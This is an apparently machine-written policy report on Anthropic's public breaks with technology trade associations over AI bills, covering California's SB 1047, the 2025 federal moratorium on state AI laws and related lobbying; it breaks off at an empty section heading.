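# Anthropic's public breaks with technology trade groups over frontier AI legislation

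## The trade associations and Anthropic's place in them

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is one of a small number of frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024 it has several times publicly disagreed over legislation with technology trade associations, which lobby on behalf of the member companies that fund them. The disputes concerned bills in California and other states, a 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and, in September 2026, controls on chip exports. Anthropic belonged to at least two of the associations involved and left one, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), over the chip bills.

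### Why companies lobby through associations

Large technology companies employ their own lobbyists, but trade associations offer wider reach. AI bills come up in many state capitals during the same few months, and few companies keep staff in all of them. TechNet, an association of technology executives, had offices in ten places, including Albany, Tallahassee, Sacramento and Olympia, according to a self-description collected by Tech Oversight (2024), a campaign group critical of the largest technology companies.

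Legislators may also find it harder to dismiss a complaint from an association than from one company, because an association's members employ so many people. TechNet claims more than 100 member companies with over five million employees. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claims members with 1.6 million workers and more than $100 billion in research spending. Both groups gave these figures in CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), and many of their filings open with similar sentences. An association's letter also lets a company help stop a popular bill without putting its own name to the opposition.

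Axios, reporting on a group of companies that joined TechNet, wrote that growing companies want such groups "for support and to fight off any bills they don't want." That mostly defensive service suits a company that wants fewer or later AI laws, but is poorly suited to one that wants a particular AI law to pass.

The association also gains from the arrangement. When OpenAI and the data company Scale AI joined TechNet, its president, Linda Moore, said their membership strengthened TechNet's position as the leading US organisation working with lawmakers on AI regulation. An association without AI developers would have a weaker claim to speak about AI bills.

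Associations disclose little about how they settle on a position when their members disagree, but two have described their rules in general terms, and the rules differ. ITI relies on consensus. A spokesperson told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Anthropic left ITI because of the membership's "broad consensus position" against three chip bills. Anthropic supported all three, so consensus here must mean something closer to a large majority than to unanimity. ITI is also big enough for one objector to make little difference. It represents 80 companies, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), given to a Senate committee on ITI's behalf.

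The Chamber of Progress is a centre-left technology policy group whose corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them, according to its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*. The group sets its principles and keeps to them "even when our partners disagree." It also says it does not speak for any individual partner. It therefore doesn't quite fit the usual definition of a trade association, although technology companies fund it and it lobbies on the bills that concern them.

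A letter from ITI is evidence of what most of its members want, while one from the Chamber of Progress is evidence of what its staff think and what its funders are willing to keep funding. In either group, a company that objects to a letter can first try to get it softened or held back, and if it succeeds, outsiders do not hear of the disagreement. The public breaks are therefore probably a small share of the disagreements, the ones that private persuasion did not resolve or that the company had reasons to make public.

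### Seven associations

Of the trade associations, TechNet has the best-documented history with Anthropic. It lobbies in Washington and in the states, and its members range from startups to the largest companies in the industry. According to Tech Oversight, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were members by January 2022. The order of TechNet's *Member Announcements* shows that, among the newer AI companies, OpenAI joined first, then Anthropic, then Cohere, which develops models for businesses.

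CCIA dates from 1972 and says it advocates open markets, open systems and open networks. It lobbies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and runs a litigation centre that challenges laws in court. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta have been members.

ITI represents hardware companies as well as software and services companies, which explains its interest in chip exports. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI among ITI's members, and Axios adds Google.

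The Chamber of Progress was founded in 2020, and its members include Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Kouri Marshall, its director of state government relations, told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers should be inviting innovation and "not driving it away from the state."

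NetChoice is an association of online businesses that campaigns for free enterprise and free expression on the internet. It gave Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, as examples of its members' services in a joint brief with CCIA and the Chamber of Progress in the government's competition case against Amazon (CCIA, 2023).

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) runs CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas. In a joint brief with TechNet (2025), it called itself the largest technology trade association in North America and said it represented companies of every size in a $537 billion consumer technology industry.

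The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is the state's general business lobby, with members far outside technology. It organises coalition letters on California bills, which the technology associations then sign.

The memberships overlap heavily. Google appears, directly or through YouTube, in five of these seven bodies, and Amazon in four. When TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress each write to a governor against the same bill, the three letters represent many of the same companies. A company can also lobby in its own name alongside its trade association. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has separate entries for Google and for ITI, of which Google is a member. Counting letters or listed names therefore overstates how many independent judgements support a position.

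### Which associations Anthropic joined

TechNet announced Anthropic as a new member on 6 June 2024, according to the association's list of press releases, together with the payments company Block, the pet-care marketplace Rover and the investment fund SV Angel. The California legislature was then considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so Anthropic joined during the first big fight over a law aimed at companies like itself. Whether it was still a member in October 2026 is unconfirmed.

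Axios reported on 8 September 2026 that Anthropic was ending its ITI membership, but the date it joined is not established. A March 2026 Reuters story about ITI's support for Anthropic did not include the company in its list of ITI members. Reuters was only giving examples, though, and the omission could as easily be an oversight as a sign that Anthropic joined later.

It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic is a member of CCIA, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CTA or CalChamber. Several associations filed briefs for Anthropic in its court cases, but these are weak evidence of membership, because an association may support a company in court when the ruling would affect its other members. The Chamber of Progress signed one such filing, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and the Cato Institute, a think tank. Neither of these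 two is a trade association, so their support did not depend on Anthropic being a member.

### Dissent, disagreement and resignation

In this report, Anthropic breaks with a trade association when it publicly takes a position on a bill that contradicts the association's. The kind of break, and much of what Anthropic could lose by it, depend on its relationship with the association at the time.

A break counts as dissent if Anthropic is a member of the association and remains one. The company continues to pay for lobbying against its own position, but it keeps its access to the association's staff and its say in the next letter. Other members may listen to it less, however. Dissent also hurts the association, because a legislator who receives a letter in the industry's name can point to a member that disagrees with it. Judging by the date Anthropic joined, its position on SB 1047 in the summer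 of 2024 was dissent from TechNet.

If Anthropic does not belong to an association, opposing its position is disagreement rather than dissent. Other companies, investors or officials may still hold that opposition against Anthropic, but the association has little to withdraw and can still claim to speak for its own members. Anthropic's differences with CCIA and the Chamber of Progress count as disagreement unless evidence of membership turns up. The later cases involving TechNet count as dissent only if Anthropic was still a member at the time.

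Resignation has the clearest drawbacks. The company loses the association's help on every subject, including those on which the two agree, and its chance to change the next position from inside. Its departure also makes the association more united. With Anthropic on its way out, ITI's spokesperson could tell Axios that "our membership is aligned" against the chip bills. But lawmakers have more reason to take a company's position seriously when the company has given something up for it. A company risks little by endorsing a bill, particularly one that is likely to fail anyway, and leaving an association is harder to dismiss as public relations.

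These consequences are all within the industry. A break can also cause trouble with a government or political donors, and the type of break may hardly matter to them. For example, a White House official annoyed by Anthropic's support for a state law has no reason to care whether the company was a TechNet member that year.

### The terms of the bills

Each statute defines a frontier developer by computing power, the cost of training a model, the company's revenue, or a combination of these. The definition determines how many of an association's members a bill would regulate. Rover, which joined TechNet on the same day as Anthropic, is unlikely ever to train a frontier model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the limited reach of such laws in defending "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies", which he did not regard as a real danger to American leadership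 in AI. Companies below the threshold may still object because they buy access to the regulated models and expect developers to pass the costs on, or because they expect a later bill to lower the threshold.

Much of the dispute is over whether states or the federal government should write the rules. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It also comes up outside AI, as when TechNet, four days after Anthropic joined it, and its partners in a privacy coalition asked Congress for a single national privacy standard. Under total preemption, the federal rule replaces whatever the states have enacted. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 differed from both because it would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without setting a federal AI standard in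 their place. A company can consistently oppose the moratorium and favour preemption by a federal law it considers strong enough. Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill contains a preemption clause.

Lobbyists also have formal terms for positions between support and opposition. A lobbyist who takes an "oppose unless amended" position objects to a bill as written and names the changes that would end the objection. TechNet took this position on the American Privacy Rights Act in May 2024, when it urged a House committee to oppose the bill unless Congress made substantive changes. One who takes a "support if amended" position promises to support the bill if the named changes are made. Neither position is an endorsement, and they commit the lobbyist to different things even when the requested amendments are identical. A group that opposes unless amended can go quiet once it gets its changes,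 because it promised only to stop objecting, but a company that supports if amended has publicly committed to backing the bill and will look foolish if it then does not. In California, legislators see the distinction directly because committee staff print the registered positions in their analysis of each bill.

### The cases in order

- **July to September 2024:** SB 1047 in California. Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave the amended bill a qualified approval, while the associations called for a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
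- **May to July 2025:** the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate struck it from a budget bill.
- **September 2025:** SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers. Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes, and Newsom signed it.
- **2026:** state bills on outside audits and evaluations of frontier models.
- **September 2026:** three federal bills on chip exports, and Anthropic's resignation from ITI.

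## SB 1047: qualified approval against the associations' call for a veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

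### What the bill required

The early versions required developers to judge, before training a model, whether it would have hazardous capabilities. A developer that could rule them out could make a "positive safety determination", which it had to certify under penalty of perjury to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not rule them out had to take precautions, including the ability to shut the model down. This account comes from the bill's opponents, in a coalition letter of 8 May 2024 published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). In late April, Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, which the opponents called a change of terminology.

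The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that both used more than 10^26 computing operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. The April version had also covered any model that performed as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further to adapt it) became a regulated developer only if the fine-tuning exceeded a second computing threshold and cost more than $10 million.

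A "critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to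 report a safety incident to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps are about $10 million and $30 million. For a violation that did neither, such as failing to publish a protocol, the main remedy was an injunction, a court order to comply.

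### The opposition in May

Ten organisations signed the May letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, including CCIA, TechNet, SIIA and CalChamber, whose policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed on behalf of the group. The others were the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a manufacturers' association, and groups for advertisers, market researchers, land title companies and businesses that want limits on civil lawsuits. They opposed the bill outright and did not offer to drop their opposition in return for particular amendments. Anthropic joined TechNet four weeks after the association signed the letter.

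Many of the coalition's complaints were about drafting, and amendments could address them. The signatories wrote that terms such as "hazardous capability" were vague and that nobody could honestly certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury. They also thought the Frontier Model Division's powers were too broad and the customer checks for data centres too intrusive.

Other objections concerned the bill's purpose. The coalition held that national security risks were a federal matter, and that California should at least wait for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finish its testing guidelines. It wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It also argued that size was a poor measure of danger, because a small model built for malicious purposes could do more damage than a large, responsible one. It wanted users who intended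 harm to be liable, since a developer cannot foresee every misuse. This mattered most for open models, whose developers cannot monitor or shut down the copies that other people run. No amendment could resolve all of these objections and still leave a state law on frontier developers.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a letter marked "Support if Amended" to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but would commit to supporting it if the committee adopted all the company's proposals. If the committee adopted only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support it.

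Anthropic shared most of the coalition's practical complaints but rejected its view of who should be liable. Dempsey wrote that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot realistically prevent it. AI developers, however, can train a model to refuse, so in his view they have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. He proposed what he called a deterrence model. The state would require every developer of a covered model to publish a protocol but would let the developer decide its contents. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else carried out the attack.

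Six major requests followed from this:

- **Enforcement before harm.** Anthropic wanted to limit it to developers who failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its own policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.
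- **Liability after harm.** Courts should consider the quality of the protocol when they decided whether a developer had taken "reasonable care".
- **The regulator.** The Frontier Model Division should go. The state's Government Operations Agency would have only the power to raise the threshold for covered models, which would narrow the law over time.
- **Pricing.** Anthropic asked the committee to delete a section on uniform prices for computing power and AI models, because it had nothing to do with catastrophes.
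- **Customer checks.** It wanted the identification duties for computing clusters deleted as a duplicate of federal requirements.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection should cover only reports of false statements or of non-compliance with the protocol.

The whistleblower request fits poorly with the safety case in the rest of the letter. It would have removed the bill's protection from an employee who thought a model was dangerous but couldn't point to a breach of the company's own protocol. Anthropic worried that broad language would encourage spurious complaints and expose trade secrets.

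The letter also listed nine smaller changes. Anthropic wanted looser rules on documenting tests in advance, since training can take months, and it wanted to remove wording that might have barred outside testers from a model not yet tested. It also asked to delete references to perjury, and to change the definition of critical harm by removing an open-ended clause and excluding military and intelligence operations in line with US objectives. Developers would publish their protocols instead of filing them with a regulator, and the whistleblower duties would no longer cover contractors, a group Dempsey thought could include food vendors. Anthropic also requested a more objective threshold for when a fine-tuned model counts as new, secure storage instead of deletion as a court remedy, and 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

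### Which requests the legislature met

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Calvin described the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Assembly amended the text again on 22 August, so the table compares each of Anthropic's requests with the bill as finally passed.

| Anthropic's request | Result | Final text |
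|---|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | In part | Main civil penalties need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions remain for any violation |
| Weigh the protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Met | Quality is a relevant factor, though not conclusive |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | In part | Division gone; the Government Operations Agency takes over guidance, audit rules and thresholds |
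| Delete uniform pricing | Met | Section removed |
| Delete customer checks for computing clusters | Refused | Checks remain |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Refused | Covers reports of unreasonable risk even where the employer broke no law |
| Loosen rules on documenting tests | In part | Details due before release, no longer before training, but others must still be able to replicate the tests |
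| Allow outside testing of untested models | Met, on a plain reading | "Reasonable evaluation" exempt from the duties that precede use |
| Remove perjury | Met | No new criminal penalties |
| Narrow "critical harm" | Refused | Open-ended clause stays; no general military exclusion, only an exception for conflicting federal contracts |
| Publish protocols instead of filing them | In part | Redacted copy published, but the Attorney General also receives it and can see the full version |
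| Drop contractors from whistleblower rules | In part | Contractors stay covered but can use the developer's complaint process |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | In part | $10 million, without the 10% alternative |
| Replace deletion with secure storage | In part | Deletion no longer named as a remedy; secure storage not added |
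| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Refused | 72 hours |

By this reading, the legislature met four of Anthropic's requests, partly met seven and refused four. This count understates Anthropic's success because it gives a reporting deadline the same weight as the abolition of a regulator. The company got much of what it wanted on enforcement, liability and the regulator, the issues that mattered most to the deterrence model.

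The table shows where the result matched Anthropic's requests, but this does not prove that Anthropic caused each change. The May coalition had also attacked the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and Calvin credited startups and larger companies with the removal of uniform pricing. Wiener did confirm that some changes came from Anthropic. In a 15 August statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything the company requested.

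The clause on the quality of a protocol is probably the clearest case of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic explicitly asked for it, and the coalition is an unlikely source because it opposed holding developers liable at all for other people's misuse.

### Whether the amendments weakened the bill

Advocates of stricter rules were unhappy with the result. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, wrote that legislators had followed Anthropic's recommendation to loosen legal liability. The group complained that the Attorney General could previously sue for negligence before a catastrophe but could now seek only an injunction. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some experts thought the changes undermined the bill.

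Consumer Watchdog overstated the change a little, because the Attorney General could still seek penalties for an imminent threat that had not yet hurt anyone. But it was right that the amendments left a developer with a weak protocol less to fear from the state until something went wrong. The threat of penalties after a catastrophe is also a limited deterrent, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. The legislature weakened enforcement before harm further than Anthropic had asked on one point. Anthropic had been willing to keep such enforcement against a developer that published no protocol, but the final bill allowed only injunctions for that failure.

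Calvin argued that the amendments made the bill better targeted. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard for developers, and he wrote that courts would know how to apply it because it is the most common standard in existing liability law. He added that testing is iterative, and that a developer may not know before training which tests it will need. He also pointed out that the amendments created new duties. Developers would have to publish the protocols and audit reports that the earlier text required them to send to the regulator, and auditors would have to follow binding rules, with penalties for lying in a report. Anthropic had asked for public protocols but not for binding audit rules, which it soon criticised.

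The other defence was that the changes made the bill passable. Dempsey had predicted that a narrower bill would attract broader support. There is little sign that it won over the organised opponents, since CCIA, TechNet, CalChamber and SIIA all asked for a veto afterwards. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems". The full Senate had already passed a stricter version in May by 32 votes to 1. The amendments may nevertheless have been needed to get the bill through the Appropriations Committee, which had held it since 7 August and approved it, as amended, by 11 votes to 3.

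### The letter of 21 August

Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom as the amended bill headed to the Assembly floor. He described the bill as "halfway" between the original version and Anthropic's proposal. He wrote that Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

Amodei praised three effects of the bill. Companies would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them, which he called a major improvement "with very little downside". Tying liability to the quality of the protocol would give developers a reason to make it effective. The bill would also push developers to invest in research on reducing risk, which he described as a young science. He thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years.

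Most of Amodei's concerns were about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with every part of the bill, including the broad duty of reasonable care. Amodei feared that the agency could end up prescribing safety measures through the audits after all. He also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before any harm, and to the refusal of the three requests on customer checks, reporting time and whistleblowers. He expected the burdens to be manageable if the state showed restraint.

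Whether this amounted to support is disputed. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described it as support with reservations. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic and Elon Musk had "cautiously supported" the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

There are good reasons for that reading. Amodei was writing to the person who would sign or veto the bill, and a governor who accepted his assessment of its costs and benefits would presumably sign. He also contradicted the associations by calling compliance feasible and saying the bill would largely exempt smaller companies, and his view was significant because he headed a company the bill would regulate. He agreed that federal law might be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

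But Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. The July letter had stated a position in its subject line, while the August letter's subject line was just "SB 1047 (Wiener)". Amodei hoped his list of pros and cons would inform the governor's decision, and he set out principles for AI regulation that would apply "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". He also blamed the bill's proponents for much of the opposition, saying they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

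"Qualified approval" describes the letter better than "support". The legislature had not made all the changes Anthropic set out in its July letter, so Anthropic had no obligation to say anything in the bill's favour. It still publicly judged the bill worthwhile, but stopped short of an endorsement, which would have helped Wiener more and done more harm to its relations with other companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it criticised the prescriptive technical mandates in the 2024 effort, which also suggests that its approval had been lukewarm.

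### The requests for a veto

The day after Amodei's letter, the US Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby, asked Newsom to veto the bill. It called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Its main concern was open models, which small businesses use to compete with larger ones. It feared that developers might be unable to meet the bill's requirements, and that the bill would deter small businesses and startups from building AI tools with these models.

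On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress and seven other groups also called for a veto, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The others were the Bay Area Council, the Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. In their letter, which NetChoice (2024) published, the groups accepted that the bill's supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

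The associations also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it does not rebut forecasts about future models, such as Amodei's. Their complaint about the $100 million threshold was more concrete. The bill measured training costs at the "average market prices" of cloud computing, and they doubted that anyone could work out the average, because large customers negotiate individual prices. The final text eased this problem by relying on the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost.

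SIIA and CTA (2024) jointly requested a veto on 30 August, warning of damage to innovation, California's economy and national security. The largest coalition wrote on 6 September, in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024). Its fourteen signatories included CCIA, TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and chambers of commerce in Los Angeles and San Diego. They said the amendments had addressed only issues "at the edges of the bill" and that "there was no fixing" it. They would support an executive order, or a new bill the next year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

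Parts of the September letter fit an earlier version of the bill better than the version sent to Newsom. Its signatories objected that developers would have to give guarantees and would be liable for harm by altered versions of their models, whatever their own role. By then the standard was reasonable care, and the bill excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. The signatories also quoted a duty on data centres to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model. The May letter has the same wording, but the final bill refers to training a covered model. They cited automated phishing as an example of how broad "critical harm" was, without mentioning that phishing would count only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

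Their remaining objections did apply to the final text. It still contained the customer checks and the shutdown requirement, and used cost and computing power to decide which models were dangerous enough to regulate. Anthropic also objected to the customer checks. TechNet signed the call for a veto sixteen days after Amodei's letter, which shows that the association did not change its position to accommodate its new member.

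### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor and Tech Policy Press. Wiener's office announced slightly different tallies at the time, 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, probably because members changed or added votes afterwards. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May to nine, even though the bill had become milder.

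Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Near the start of his veto message, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The CalChamber coalition had used a similar figure, 35 of 50, to argue that the bill put the state's lead at risk.

In explaining his veto, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Smaller, specialised models, he wrote, might prove "equally or even more dangerous" (Michigan Public, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Axios).

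None of the fifteen requests in Anthropic's July letter would have resolved Newsom's stated objections. The company had accepted the $100 million threshold and wanted the state to be able to raise it. A higher threshold would have left even more models outside the law. Amodei considered the bill's focus on large developers a strength.

The coalition, by contrast, had made both arguments since May, saying that size is a poor guide to danger and that the law should deal with risky uses. Newsom gave reasons close to the associations' own for the veto they wanted, but that doesn't prove they persuaded him. Members of Congress and several large developers had also criticised the bill or asked him to reject it, and his published reasons may not have been his only ones. His reasoning could also support a law the associations would not like, one that covers small but dangerous models and so regulates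 more of their members.

Anthropic's influence is visible in SB 1047's liability clause and, less certainly, in the weaker enforcement and the loss of the Frontier Model Division. The company had no visible effect on the bill's fate, and an unqualified request to sign might have made no difference either. Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom announced he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts, and he later assembled a working group to advise the state on AI governance.

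## The 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

The trade associations that opposed SB 1047 had argued that national security risks from AI were a matter for the federal government. Less than eight months after Newsom vetoed the bill, House Republicans proposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

### The House ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the proposed moratorium on 11 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Section 43201(c), as recorded by Tech Policy Press, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

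Before the House vote, the drafters reworded the moratorium to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce and to exempt laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

States could still have passed AI laws, but there would have been little point. The ban would also have covered many laws that didn't deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, lists dozens of measures at risk. They include Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states, civil remedies for victims of sexual deepfakes, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers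 from imitations of their voices.

### The Senate version and the broadband money

The ban could not easily stay in the bill in that form. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose, and a ban on enforcing state laws involves no spending. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal money. Roll Call (2025) reported that his text of 5 June offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI regulations. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which funds internet networks in places that lack them. Later in June the committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that it complied with the Byrd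 Rule.

Cruz's committee insisted the pause was voluntary. A state that did not want any of the new $500 million could keep enforcing its laws, according to the press release quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. But Doug Calidas, an opponent from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2025) that the condition covered all $42 billion of BEAD money. According to a critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the federal government had already committed the money to the states, but under the new text it could not go to broadband companies until a state certified it was complying with the pause. Utah, for instance, had $317 million at stake.

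No court had to decide which reading was right, but the doubt hurt the moratorium politically because it gave senators with no strong views on AI a reason to worry about broadband in their own states.

### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect musicians and children. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses.

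The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the exemptions. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act applies almost exclusively to AI systems, so its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. They also expected years of litigation, since any company facing enforcement of a state law could probably sue to block it.

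### The supporters

The Senate Commerce Committee published a list of 41 supporters that included TechNet, ITI, CTA, NetChoice, SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce. At least five of these six had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Google and Meta were also listed individually, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI.

Much of the list came from outside the technology industry, including retailers, manufacturers, meat companies, oil producers and two associations of apartment owners. The landlords probably took an interest because San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned the use of algorithms to set rents. The broad coalition made the provision look like a general business priority, but it also shows that the moratorium would have covered much besides the safety of AI models.

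CCIA was not on the list, but it had welcomed the House version on 13 May, when its president, Matt Schruers, said it was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes" (CCIA, 2025). It is unconfirmed whether the Chamber of Progress took a position.

The moratorium's supporters emphasized different things. Statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* show CTA and the US Chamber explicitly asking for the ten-year moratorium. ITI wrote mainly about the $500 million for infrastructure and the need for a "predictable national framework". TechNet was flexible about the length of the pause, and its president, Linda Moore, applauded the agreement when Cruz and Blackburn announced five years instead of ten.

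AI companies had "largely deferred to trade associations" in the lobbying fight, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), but Anthropic opposed the moratorium publicly. If it was still a member of TechNet in June 2025, this was another case of dissent from a trade group it belonged to.

### The argument from conflicting state laws

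Gary Shapiro (2025), the head of the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), made the associations' case in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 24 June. He wrote that states and cities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, many of them overlapping or contradictory. He argued that large companies could afford to comply with them all but startups could not, so state regulation protected the powerful firms it was meant to restrain, and he noted that more than 80% of CTA's members were small businesses. He said a pause would give Congress time to write a single national law, much as Congress had kept states from taxing the early internet in the 1990s. In the meantime, he wrote, states could still enforce laws that applied to everyone, such as those against fraud or discrimination. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

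The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) reported that a quarter of small business owners said they were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance worries.

This argument has some merit. A company that sells hiring software in 50 states can face 50 sets of rules, and reading them costs a small company as much as a large one. But the count of bills exaggerates the problem, because companies have to obey only the ones that pass. CCIA's economist later counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or roughly one in nine. The comparison with the 1990s is also loose, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Shapiro cited, blocked certain taxes, whereas the moratorium would have suspended most state regulation of AI. And the kind of law Anthropic wanted would not apply to small firms.

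The weakest part of the argument was its assumption that Congress would use the ten years to write a national law, which the moratorium did not require.

### Amodei's essay of 5 June

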